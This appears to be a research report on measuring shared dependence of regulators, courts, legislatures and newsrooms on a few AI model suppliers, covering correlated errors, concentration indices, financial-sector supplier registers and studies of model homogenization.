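# Measuring how far governments, courts, legislatures and the press depend on the same AI suppliers

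## What AI dependence is and how separate checks can fail together

An accountability institution is a body that can expose, correct or stop misuse of power, such as an agency watchdog, a regulator, a court, a legislature or a news organization. Democracies keep several of them partly so that one may catch what another misses, which works best when they make different mistakes. Many of these bodies now use AI tools, and a few companies supply most of the large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) that such tools run on. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that systems built on people are inherently less prone to correlated failure. It also cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces. Because that figure covers businesses, it doesn't show how far courts, legislatures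 or newspapers depend on the same companies, or whether it matters if they do.

Suppose a benefits agency adopts a new reading of its eligibility rule and stops payments to 9,000 people. The reading is wrong because an exception in an annex protects most of them. Four institutions could catch the mistake. The agency's regulator reviews the change, a judge hears one claimant's appeal, a legislative committee calls in the agency's director, and a newspaper obtains the file. The file is long and all four are short of time, so each uses an AI tool to summarize it. The tools have different names and vendors, but all run on the same base model, the general-purpose model on which a product is built. This model tends to drop exceptions that appear in annexes, so all four summaries omit this one, and nobody reads the annex itself.

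Relying on a shared summary makes the four institutions much more likely to miss the exception together. Suppose each of them, working alone, misses it one time in five. If their misses are independent, all four miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or once in 625 cases. If all four instead trust a shared summary that drops the exception one time in five, the probability is 0.2. Even partial reliance removes most of the protection. If all four trust the summary in the same 30% of cases and work independently in the rest, the probability is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.0016, about 0.061, or one case in sixteen. Each institution's own miss rate is 20% in all three scenarios, so an audit of any one of them would not detect the increase in shared failures.

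The case is invented, but parts of it have real counterparts. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use an AI assistant named Elsa. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites a Republican aide who said a congressional subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. The legal publisher Thomson Reuters claims in its marketing that federal courts have adopted its AI product CoCounsel. These examples don't establish that several checks have ever relied on the same base model for the same matter.

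### Access, use and dependence

In this report, an institution depends on an AI system it uses if its work would stop, slow or worsen when the system failed or the supplier withdrew it. Access alone does not show dependence. The US House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's assistant Copilot in 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that roughly half were in use by August 2026. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* reproduces in full a memo that offers every Senate employee a free licence for either Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT, as well as free use of Copilot Chat. A count of licences would put Senate access at 100%, but we could learn almost nothing from it about how a ChatGPT outage would affect a Senate office's work.

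An office can also use AI without depending on it. One Republican staffer's boss occasionally has chatbots draw cartoons of himself, and the office could do its work without them. A 22-year-old press secretary told the Post that AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, saves her three or four hours a week. Without it her work would slow, so by the definition above she depends on it, if mildly. Licence counts and even usage logs can only approximate dependence, because it is defined by what would happen if the AI were taken away.

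Two further properties decide how much a dependence matters. The first is criticality, which is how much an institution's core duty depends on a given AI use. The term comes from financial regulation, where the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) defines a critical AI service as one whose failure could significantly impair a financial firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. For a legislature, the equivalent would be a service whose failure could significantly impair lawmaking or oversight of the executive. Using AI for the subcommittee's hearing questions is therefore much more critical than using it for a press secretary's contact list, though one chatbot subscription could serve both. The criticality of a use can also change over time. The Board,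 an international body that coordinates financial regulators, recommends reassessing it periodically and notes that existing measurements tend to rely on institutions' own ratings of what is critical.

Substitutability is how quickly and cheaply an institution could replace a supplier or work without it. The Financial Stability Board's proposed indicators include switching costs, the time a switch takes, the relative cost and performance of the alternatives, and the number of competing providers. The number of providers is the easiest to collect and probably the least informative. When the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, cut off staff access to Claude during a dispute between the government and Anthropic, ChatGPT and Gemini stayed available. But an FDA employee quoted in NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* said that there was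 "no substitute" for study reviews, regulatory writing and statistical coding, and that the decision would wipe out 18 months of effort, much of it spent training reviewers to write prompts. This is one anonymous person's opinion, but it shows that switching can require retraining people, which a list of approved alternatives leaves out.

### Products, base models and hosts

A supplier is any company that provides an AI product, model or hosting service, and one product may depend on several suppliers. The Financial Stability Board divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and user-facing applications. It calls a company further up a supplier's own chain an "nth party". For accountability institutions, the easiest layers to trace are the product that staff open, the base model that produces the answer, and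 the cloud host that runs the model.

Elsa is the FDA's own product. According to VICE's *FDA Wants an AI Tool Called ‘Elsa’ to Review Drug Safety*, it runs on GovCloud, an Amazon cloud service for government. Its main model was Claude until the dispute, when staff learned from a banner on an internal site that Gemini would become the primary model. The name stayed the same, so an inventory entry reading "Elsa" would not show the change. Just after the department emailed employees that they could no longer log in to Claude, the FDA employee who spoke to NOTUS could still reach it through Elsa.

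It is harder to tell which suppliers Copilot depends on. From January 2026, Microsoft turned on Anthropic's models by default in Copilot for most commercial customers. It left them off by default in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association countries and the United Kingdom, and did not offer them in its government clouds. Berry (2026) points out in *Data Risks* that requests to those models leave Microsoft's infrastructure and go to Anthropic's data centres, which are mostly inside Amazon's and Google's clouds. In July, Microsoft notified administrators that OpenAI's models in Copilot could run either on Microsoft's Azure cloud or on OpenAI's own infrastructure (*OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*, 2026). The second option would be switched on automatically unless the customer refused it by 24 July.

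The US Senate uses Copilot Chat in Microsoft's government cloud, while a newspaper might use Copilot through a commercial subscription. Both could report that they use "Copilot" even though they rely on different sets of base models, so counting product names would overstate what they share.

It is just as easy to overlook a supplier that two institutions share. Constellation Research's *Thomson Reuters brings agentic AI to legal workflows* reports that Thomson Reuters contracts with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for the models behind CoCounsel Legal, and with the four big cloud providers. The company has also announced its own model, Thomson, for one CoCounsel function, and says its strategy is to match models to tasks. A court with CoCounsel and a regulator with Elsa would thus share Google as a model supplier, even though their product lists have no names in common. An outsider can't tell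 whether Google's model wrote any particular summary for the court.

### How separate checks fail together

Joint failure means that two or more institutions fail at the same time, or on the same matter, from one cause. The cause can be loss of service, shared error or shared steering, and each requires different evidence.

Loss of service is the plainest way separate checks can fail together, and institutions find out promptly when it happens. The tools stop because of an outage, a supplier's withdrawal, or a legal ban, as when President Trump, according to PBS, told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI immediately. The effect depends heavily on which layer is disrupted. An outage at a cloud host can take down every product that runs there, whatever its brand. A ban on a model supplier may leave a product running if the vendor can swap models, as happened with Elsa, and an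 order to federal agencies doesn't by itself bind a newspaper. Measuring exposure would require knowing which institutions share a supplier at each layer, how critical the affected uses are, how long a switch takes, and whether staff can do the job by hand.

With shared error, the tools keep working but give several institutions the same wrong answer, as in the benefits case. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes a related idea, the "component sharing hypothesis", which it traces to 2022 work by Bommasani and colleagues. The hypothesis is that organizations become more likely to exclude the same people when they adopt the same underlying model, or models trained on the same data. Supplier lists are not enough to determine whether this also applies to courts and watchdogs. The direct measure of shared error is error agreement, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer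 when both are wrong. Measuring it requires tasks with known answers.

It also requires an independence baseline, the amount of agreement to expect if the models erred independently. If a question has one right option and three wrong ones that are equally likely to be chosen, two independent models that both err will pick the same wrong option a third of the time, so only agreement above 33% suggests a common cause. Real wrong options are seldom equally likely to be chosen, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that estimates of excess agreement between models can virtually disappear depending on choices the analyst makes. Even when models agree on a wrong answer, the institutions using them may not fail together, so someone would also have to measure how often clerks, aides and editors catch the error before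 it does harm.

Shared steering is the deliberate shaping of what the tools produce. A supplier can do this openly. For example, the House's Copilot refuses to write criticism of parties, politicians or political groups, but staff encounter this restriction and can work around it. Choices about sources are harder to see. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) distinguishes what a model learned in training from what it looks up while answering, and argues that AI companies' largely unnoticed decisions about both now shape what people are told. A journalist and a committee aide who ask about the same agency could receive answers drawn from the same narrowed set of documents, even if neither answer contains an error.

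Governments can also steer models. Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told IT Brew that enough official pressure on all the big providers would produce models that "function exactly the same". Nobody has observed this yet, but if the prediction came true, an institution would gain little protection against this kind of failure by spreading its work over several suppliers. Detecting steering would require asking the same products a fixed set of politically sensitive questions every month and recording changes in models, refusal rules and sources.

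### Concentration, overlap and one index

Concentration is how far use gathers in a few suppliers. Overlap is how far two institutions rely on the same suppliers or base models. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is one supplier's share as a fraction of the total. A single supplier gives 1, and four equal ones give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25.

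*Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* (Stan, 2026) bases its figure on House spending records. That share alone adds 0.88² = 0.7744 to the HHI. The other 12% adds almost nothing if many small suppliers split it, and 0.12² = 0.0144 if one company holds it all, so the HHI is between about 0.77 and 0.79, which is very high. This index covers only visible spending at the product layer, so it may not count the Republican aide who told the Post that he had loaded years of text messages into a personal Claude account.

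The HHI of institutions' pooled AI use doesn't show whether they share suppliers, so assessing the risk of joint failure also requires a measure of overlap. If four institutions use equal amounts of AI, and each uses a single supplier that none of the others use, the pooled HHI is 0.25. It is also 0.25 if all four divide their work equally among the same four suppliers. An outage at one supplier would stop one institution's AI tools in the first case, but would disrupt a quarter of the AI-assisted work at every institution in the second.

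### Three views and the questions between them

One view is that the practical approach is to count suppliers by mapping who relies on whom for critical work, as the Financial Stability Board encourages financial authorities to do. Another is that one must compare errors. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) supports this view by proving, in a model of hiring, that two firms sharing an algorithm can make worse decisions overall than if each used its own judgment, even when the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's judgment and nothing breaks down. The sceptical view is that the risk is small or acceptable. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), also mainly about hiring, concludes that the commonly cited objections to a single shared algorithm fail and that the remaining ones are not decisive.

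Four questions divide these views:

1. What do procurement records, surveys and use-case inventories (the lists of AI uses that government bodies publish) show about who relies on which supplier? If they stop at product names, there is little for the first view to count.
2. Do shared models lead to shared mistakes once staff have reviewed the output?
3. Which index should one calculate, given that concentration, overlap and error agreement can move in different directions?
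4. Would any of these indices rise early enough for an institution to change course before several checks failed at once?

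## The case for counting suppliers

The first reason to count suppliers is to identify in advance which institutions would lose service in an outage. This requires a list of which host each institution runs on, which researchers can compile without testing a model or waiting for a failure.

A Google Cloud outage affected several European financial firms for hours in October 2026, and a 24-hour Microsoft outage followed in November, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. The first annual EU report on failures of information and communication technology (ICT) in finance found that third parties caused a third of them, according to Walker (2026), *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. That figure doesn't show how many firms were affected at once, but it is large enough to make third-party failures worth tracking.

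A map of suppliers can also reveal connections that product names hide. Suppose four invented institutions each list one critical AI use, with the product, base model and host behind it:

| Institution | Critical use | Product | Base model | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Reviewing case files | A | Model X | Cloud 1 |
| Court | Checking citations | B | Model X | Cloud 2 |
| Legislature | Preparing hearings | C | Model X | Cloud 1 |
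| Newspaper | Searching leaked files | D | Model Y | Cloud 1 |

The four institutions have no product in common. But if the developer of Model X withdrew it, the regulator, the court and the legislature would all lose a critical tool. An outage at Cloud 1 would disrupt the regulator, the legislature and the newspaper.

People who hold the other two views also need such a map. A researcher who wants to compare errors has to know which models the institutions use, and a sceptic who thinks few checks share a supplier can only show it by counting.

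### What financial supervisors count

The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 on how they monitor AI and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. A large majority collect data on AI adoption, most often by sending firms a questionnaire. The next most common method is searching public sources, which can include job advertisements, patents and company filings. Over a third of the respondents with supervisory powers also have AI-related reporting in place. Firms can decline to take part in most of these exercises. Just over half of the supervisors that collect data publish aggregate findings.

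The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, run one of the most informative public surveys. According to the Financial Stability Board's summary, third parties implemented 33% of firms' AI use cases in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model providers made up 44% of the providers that firms named, up from 18%. Supporters of counting hope for results like these, because a repeated question showed reliance on outside suppliers rising while nothing had yet gone wrong. However, the 2022 survey covered "machine learning" and the 2024 survey covered "artificial intelligence", so part of the rise could come from firms counting different things.

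The same survey suggests that much of this reliance was shallow. Firms rated only about 16% of third-party implementations as highly material. Third-party implementations made up 33% of AI uses, so about 5% of all uses were both third-party and highly material.

From such surveys and from its earlier work on third-party risk, the Financial Stability Board assembled a longer set of indicators. The ones that matter most here are:

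- the share of AI applications that third parties provide;
- registers of critical AI services and their providers, which supervisors would compile from firms' own data;
- the number of critical AI services that rest on one provider, or on several closely connected ones;
- the number of systemically important firms (those whose failure could destabilize the financial system) that use third-party AI in critical operations;
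- the relative cost and performance of widely used AI services, as a test of substitutability.

The last of these uses public price lists and leaderboards that rank models by performance. If a rival model does similar work at a similar price, a firm could in principle switch to it. The Board also suggests counting ordinary third-party business software that contains AI, since a firm may rely on a model it never chose.

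The Board acknowledges that fewer than half of the respondents collect monitoring data annually, and none more often. If suppliers change models at random times of year, an annual count would record each change six months late on average. An annual survey could easily have missed Elsa's move from Claude to Gemini for that long.

Firms that modify an outside model in-house also classify it inconsistently, some as "third-party" and others as "internally developed". Two banks that both run only modified versions of the same model could therefore report third-party shares of 100% and 0%. The Financial Stability Board also found little evidence that authorities assess in any depth how easily a supplier could be replaced.

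The most important gap for joint failure is in measuring correlated behaviour, such as many firms' models recommending the same trade at once. Direct indicators, such as stress test results or a measure of how AI models interact, are not available. The Board therefore proposes proxies, including the number of firms that use each popular pre-trained model and statistical work like academics' studies of trading during ChatGPT outages. It adds that there is still little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes. Nobody has yet shown that the number of firms using the same model predicts how similarly they behave.

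### Laws that compel disclosure

Supervisors in the EU and the UK can require firms to provide data about technology suppliers in general. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) took effect on 17 January 2025, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. It requires each financial firm to keep a register detailing its contracts for ICT services. The registers also identify the providers that support a firm's critical or important functions, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

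The three European supervisory authorities, which cover banking, securities, and insurance and pensions, used these registers to decide which suppliers to oversee directly. Spain's central bank, the Banco de España, dates their collection to April and May 2025. According to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), published by ESMA, the securities authority, the three then worked with national supervisors to assess each provider's systemic importance, its role in firms' critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. They notified the providers they judged critical, considered their objections, and published the final list on 18 November 2025. They finished ten months after the law took effect, which is good evidence that mapping suppliers across a large sector is feasible.

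ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains 19 companies. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, telecoms groups such as Deutsche Telekom, data centre operators such as Equinix, and consultancies such as Accenture, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. As of 2 December 2026, the list still had no company devoted purely to AI. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, told Reuters that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future. CNA also quotes Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank, who expects an AI company on the list "sooner rather than later".

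Their absence could mean that European finance did not yet depend heavily on AI models in spring 2025, or it could result from the method. The Financial Stability Board notes that firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract, so a register of contracts could easily miss the models' developers.

The UK's regime gives regulators power over the suppliers themselves. National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026) traces it to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, with rules in force since 1 January 2025. Once the Treasury designates a supplier as a "critical third party", the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can gather information from it, assess its resilience and make rules for it. Designated suppliers must also test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major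 incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026).

The government's release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), names the first four UK designations, effective 13 July 2026: the regional arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). Five of the nine UK names (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg) belong to groups also on the EU list. Again, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears. Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the Treasury in January to designate critical AI and cloud providers. After the July designations, the committee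 said the government may need to add specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

Some of these hosts also run tools that accountability institutions use, such as Elsa and CoCounsel. But UK oversight covers only the systemic services that a supplier provides to finance, so the designation does not create a supervisor for the cloud services that a court gets from the same company.

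### Which indicators would work outside finance

The number of critical services that depend on one provider is the measure that transfers best from banking. It means the same thing for a court as for a bank, and calculating it doesn't require estimating money or market share. But an institution would need to know the base model and host behind each product, and would have to get that information from the vendor and keep it up to date.

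The third-party share transfers worst. Few courts, legislatures or newspapers are likely to train a large language model of their own, so the true share would be close to 100% almost everywhere and would barely change from year to year. Most exceptions would come from labelling, for instance if the FDA counted Elsa as its own. A more useful measure would be the share of an institution's AI work that could continue on a model stored on its own machines. The Financial Stability Board suggests a similar measure, the share of applications that run off premises, and points out that open-weight models (whose learned parameters anyone can download) can reduce dependence on particular providers.

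A register of critical uses would also transfer to these institutions if each first decided what its core duty is. For a court, that could be deciding cases on the evidence and the law. For a legislature, it might be passing laws and questioning the executive. Newspapers have no statutory duty, but an editor could reasonably call a tool critical if an investigation would stop without it. However, users would be rating themselves. A judge who marks a drafting tool as critical comes close to admitting that a machine shapes the judgments, and an editor has a similar reason to understate reliance on AI. Banks may feel some of this pressure too, so the UK's 16% could reflect caution either in using AI or in describing that use.

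Cost and performance comparisons are public, so this indicator would need no cooperation. But it is weak evidence that one product can replace another. A leaderboard that put Gemini level with Claude would not have reflected the retraining that the FDA faced. Courts would also have to approve a replacement before using it on confidential files. The time a switch takes is a better guide. An institution could measure it directly by doing a week's real work on a second product and recording the extra hours and the tasks that staff couldn't complete.

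In finance, the Board can suggest weighting firms by their share of the sector's assets, but there is no obvious equivalent measure of systemic importance for governments, courts, legislatures and the press. A supreme court matters more than a small-town newspaper in most disputes, yet that newspaper may be the only institution watching the town's council. A sensible weight would depend on how many other institutions provide the same oversight, so researchers would need to map who oversees whom before they map suppliers.

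### Who could collect the data

Financial supervisors get their data because the law lets them demand it. No single body has that power over agencies, courts, legislatures and newspapers together. A legislature can usually demand records from an agency, but it has much less power over the courts and should have even less over the press.

Creating such a body would be dangerous, because its register would show exactly which supplier each oversight institution depends on. A government that wanted to weaken oversight could use it to find a company whose withdrawal would disrupt a hostile committee, a court and two newspapers at once. Governments already intervene in supply, as when Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI. An entry such as "searching leaked files" could also reveal that a newspaper is investigating something. Accountability institutions therefore can't safely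 copy the compulsory reporting that makes the financial data good.

The obvious alternative is self-reporting, with each institution keeping its own register in a common format and publishing what it can, much as US agencies already publish use-case inventories. The Financial Stability Board warns that voluntary surveys suffer from selection bias, and the effect can be large. Suppose that 40 out of 100 courts rely on one supplier. If only half of those 40 reply, because heavy users are reluctant to say so, and 90% of the other 60 do, the survey would show 20 users among 74 replies, or 27% instead of 40%. Short forms help to some extent. One authority told the Board that its voluntary survey got a very high response rate because the questions were simple. A form for courts or newsrooms could ask for just the product, the base model, the host and what work would stop without them.

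A national audit office could check some of these answers. It typically has access to government accounts, so it could compare an agency's register with the agency's invoices and contracts. But it may not have authority to audit the courts or the legislature, and it should not inspect a newspaper's software. The audit office is also a check on government and may well use the same suppliers, so someone else would have to audit its own entry.

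Independent researchers could cover all the institutions at once, using published contracts, job advertisements and staff policies. They need nobody's permission and have no power to punish anyone. But public sources often lack detail about how critical a use is, as the Financial Stability Board found for finance. Researchers could fill part of the gap by collecting registers in confidence and publishing only totals, such as the number of courts that rely on each base model for a critical task. Totals protect an institution only when its group is large. In a country with one national broadcaster, a figure for national broadcasters would reveal its supplier.

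Suppliers are another possible source, but the Board's members have hardly tried them, since their surveys generally don't involve AI providers. A model developer could report how many courts, legislative offices and newsrooms it serves without naming any of them. Its count would miss customers who reach its model through another company's product, and it would not know which uses are critical. The institutions could supply both missing pieces of information if their next contracts required vendors to name the base model and the host, and to give notice before changing either.

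## The case for comparing errors

Even if every court, agency and newsroom disclosed which base model and host each of its tools uses, the disclosures would not show whether the tools make the same mistakes, because models from rival companies may fail on the same cases and two models from one company may fail on different ones.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used an audit of commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, with three competing systems for each of eleven datasets. In all eleven, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken commands, Microsoft's system got 21.7% wrong, IBM's 25.9% and Google's 47.2%. With independent errors, all three would have failed on 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472,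 or about 2.7%, of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%.

Upgrades did little to fix the errors that all three systems shared. When one system improved, on average only 10% of the improvement came from fixing these errors, although they made up 27% of those it could have fixed.

These systems date from 2020 to 2022 and did narrow tasks such as recognizing commands, so the figures may not hold for today's language models. Some recordings may also be hard for any system, and Toups and colleagues deliberately make no allowance for that. Researchers also disagree about how to set the baseline for language models.

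There is less evidence that models from the same company make different errors from one another. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) treats a developer's raw model and its further-trained version as separate families because the two often behave so differently. A register that listed only the developer would count them as one.

### How a better shared ranking can lower total quality

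The theoretical argument for comparing errors, and not only suppliers, starts with a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Neither firm can see the candidates' true value, so each ranks them using either its own evaluator or an algorithm. The firms' evaluators are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring the highest candidate on its ranking who is still available.

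Take three candidates worth 10, 5 and 0. One of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the Mallows model, makes a list less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each wrong pair divides the list's probability by an accuracy parameter. Let this be 2 for the firms' own evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm. The best candidate then comes top of an evaluator's list 57% of the time, and top of the algorithm's list 59% of the time. The average values of the hires are:

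| | First hire | Second hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm uses its own ranking | 7.14 | 5.27 | 12.41 |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 7.33 | 5.00 | 12.33 |

The algorithm improves the first hire by 0.19 but worsens the second by 0.27. If the firms share a list, the second has to take whoever the algorithm ranked next, mistakes included, whereas a firm with its own list would assess the remaining candidates afresh. The more accurate tool therefore lowers the total even without a breakdown or an outside shock.

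Each firm chooses first half the time, so each averages 6.21 when both use their own rankings and 6.17 when both use the algorithm. If only one firm adopts the algorithm, it averages 6.36 and its rival averages 6.15. Each firm therefore does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than before it existed.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other standard models don't. In one of them, sharing makes no difference, and in another the second firm can do better by reusing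 its rival's list.

The loss is also small, at 0.7% in the example above and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples. If the algorithm's accuracy rises from 2.15 to 2.25, sharing gives the better result, 12.44 compared with 12.41.

### Shared components and outcome homogenization

Real institutions seldom share a whole decision procedure. They are more likely to share parts of one, such as a base model or its training data. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose the component-sharing hypothesis, under which such shared parts make systems more likely to fail the same people. They call the result outcome homogenization and measure it as a ratio:

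H = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' separate failure rates

If errors are independent, H is 1. In the benefits case from the start of this report, the denominator is 0.0016. If all four institutions trust one summary, H is 0.2 ÷ 0.0016 = 125, and if they trust it in only 30% of cases, H is still about 38. The highest possible value depends on the number of systems and their failure rates. For two systems that each fail 20% of the time, H can't exceed 5, so comparing H across groups of different sizes would be misleading without also giving the joint failure rate.

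Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of sharing training data by training simple models on credit records and US census records. The models predicted different things, such as whether a person was employed or had health insurance. In one arrangement, all the models were trained on the same sample of people, and in the other, each was trained on a separate sample of the same population. Sharing the sample generally, but not always, increased the number of people whom every model got wrong. The average error rates in the two arrangements were nearly identical, so an accuracy audit would not have revealed this difference.

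*Monoculture Robust Learning* offers one explanation for this result. Suppose one case in 1,000 depends on a rare exception and the shared training set holds 1,000 cases. There is a 37% chance that the set contains no example of the exception, and every model trained on the set may then get such cases wrong. *Monoculture Robust Learning* shows that retraining on the same data can't reliably fix this kind of error, though it can help when the error comes from randomness in the training process. A set of 3,000 cases would cut the chance of having no example to 5%. Two companies that train on the same documents could therefore make the same errors even if they have no supplier in common.

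The evidence on shared models is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues tested models that detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The models they trained from scratch failed together more than those they built on CLIP, a shared image model, the opposite of what they had predicted. The researchers suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

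For text, the researchers adapted one language model, RoBERTa, in three ways. Keeping the model fixed and training only a small classifier on top led to the most homogenization, as predicted. But changing only 0.08% of the model's parameters led to about as much homogenization as retraining all of them. How a vendor adapts a base model may therefore matter as much as which one it buys. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that sharing models raises the risk of systemic exclusion at all, though Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 mathematical model.

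### From parallel hiring to sequential checks

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, firms work in parallel and compete for candidates, so a firm can't hire someone its rival has taken. Accountability institutions often review the same matter one after another, and a judge can catch an error that a regulator has already caught. Their theorem depends on firms competing for candidates, so it doesn't carry over to courts and watchdogs. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) applies it to courts without addressing this difference. The paper's further point about bad precedents fits courts better, because an early mistake can bind later judges.

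*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) is a more suitable starting point. It compares two ways of arranging a pair of fallible screens, each of which accepts a project with probability p. In parallel, a project goes ahead if either screen accepts it, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². In series, both must accept it, which has probability p². The series arrangement lets through fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones.

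A government decision under review is closer to the series arrangement, since it survives only if every check lets it stand. If two checks each miss a bad decision 20% of the time and err independently, 4% of bad decisions survive. But if the second check misses 80% of what the first one missed, 16% survive. The measurement should therefore focus on the later check's miss rate among cases the earlier check missed. Outcome homogenization (H) still applies in this setting, although the hiring theorem does not. For two checks, H equals that miss rate divided by the later check's overall miss rate, so here H is 80% ÷ 20% = 4.

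The broader warning that individual accuracy can mislead also applies here, and is more serious. Suppose both checks replace their own reading of the file with a shared tool that misses 10% of bad decisions. Each check now misses half as many as before, yet the share that gets past both rises from 4% to 10%. The tool would have to miss no more than 4% to match two independent readers, and no more than 0.16% to match four. In the hiring example, by contrast, a slight improvement in the algorithm was enough to make sharing it worthwhile.

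This comparison makes people look better than they are, because their errors aren't independent either. When Toups and colleagues compared models with board-certified dermatologists, the dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models'. Independent checks also raise more false alarms. If four independent checks each wrongly object to 5% of sound decisions, 18.5% of sound decisions will draw at least one objection, compared with 5% if all four follow the same tool.

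Not all checks run in sequence, either. *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* describes overlapping authority for government agencies and private litigants as ubiquitous, so an agency and a private litigant may pursue the same wrong separately. The sequential model also leaves out how cases reach the later check. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals work by using what losing parties know about mistakes. A claimant who points the judge to the annex can stop an error that two AI tools would have repeated. But a claimant whose adviser relies on the same kind of summary may never appeal.

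Errors can also pass from one institution's tool to another's, a risk that comparing models would miss. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) notes that decisions often form chains in which one output becomes the next input. If the court's tool receives the agency's AI summary instead of the full file, it will also miss the exception that the summary left out, even if the two models have nothing in common.

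### When one model checks another

Laboratory tests in which AI models check answers resemble sequential review more closely than the hiring model does. Lu and colleagues had 37 models solve problems in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge and judge their own and one another's solutions. Checking helped most when the two models came from different families and least when a model judged its own work. In general, the more alike the two models' solutions were, the less checking helped.

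*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when six fairly small models answered questions about medical images. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. For all six, the odds of accepting an error were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the error was their own as when it was another model's. A model that accepted half of the others' errors would accept roughly 70% to 90% of its own.

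Asking the same model to solve the problem again without seeing the first answer didn't help much, because 79% of the wrong answers came back the same or compatible. If a court uses the same model as an agency, a fresh AI reading of the file might therefore add little. Jin and colleagues got better results by asking narrow questions about a visible detail that would settle the matter. A court could similarly ask its tool to list every exception in the annexes instead of asking whether the agency's summary is right.

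Errors made by better AI tools may be harder for later checks to catch. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), weaker models make more surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves, which a checking model can reject more easily. None of these tests involved a judge, an editor or an official, so they can't show how often a person would catch errors the checking model missed.

### What to collect

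On this view, the basic data are the answers that deployed systems give to a common set of test cases. Each institution would contribute files from its own work whose correct reading is now settled, such as a benefits refusal that a court later reversed or a story that a newspaper had to correct. Researchers would run every file through every institution's product, with its usual instructions and document search, because testing only the base model would miss how the vendor adapted it. They would ask each product for the kind of output its users need, such as a case summary from the court's tool and hearing questions from the legislature's.

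The results would form what Toups and colleagues call a failure matrix, with a row for each case, a column for each system and a 1 wherever a system failed. A row of 1s is a case that every system failed. Settled files contain only errors that somebody eventually caught, so researchers would also need to plant errors, for instance by adding an exception to the annex of an otherwise ordinary file.

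Running each case several times would help separate chance errors from fixed ones. If a tool misses the exception in three runs out of ten, running it again may catch the mistake, but if it misses the exception in all ten, only a different tool or a person will. A second round should imitate sequential review by giving each later system the earlier one's output, once with the full file and once without it.

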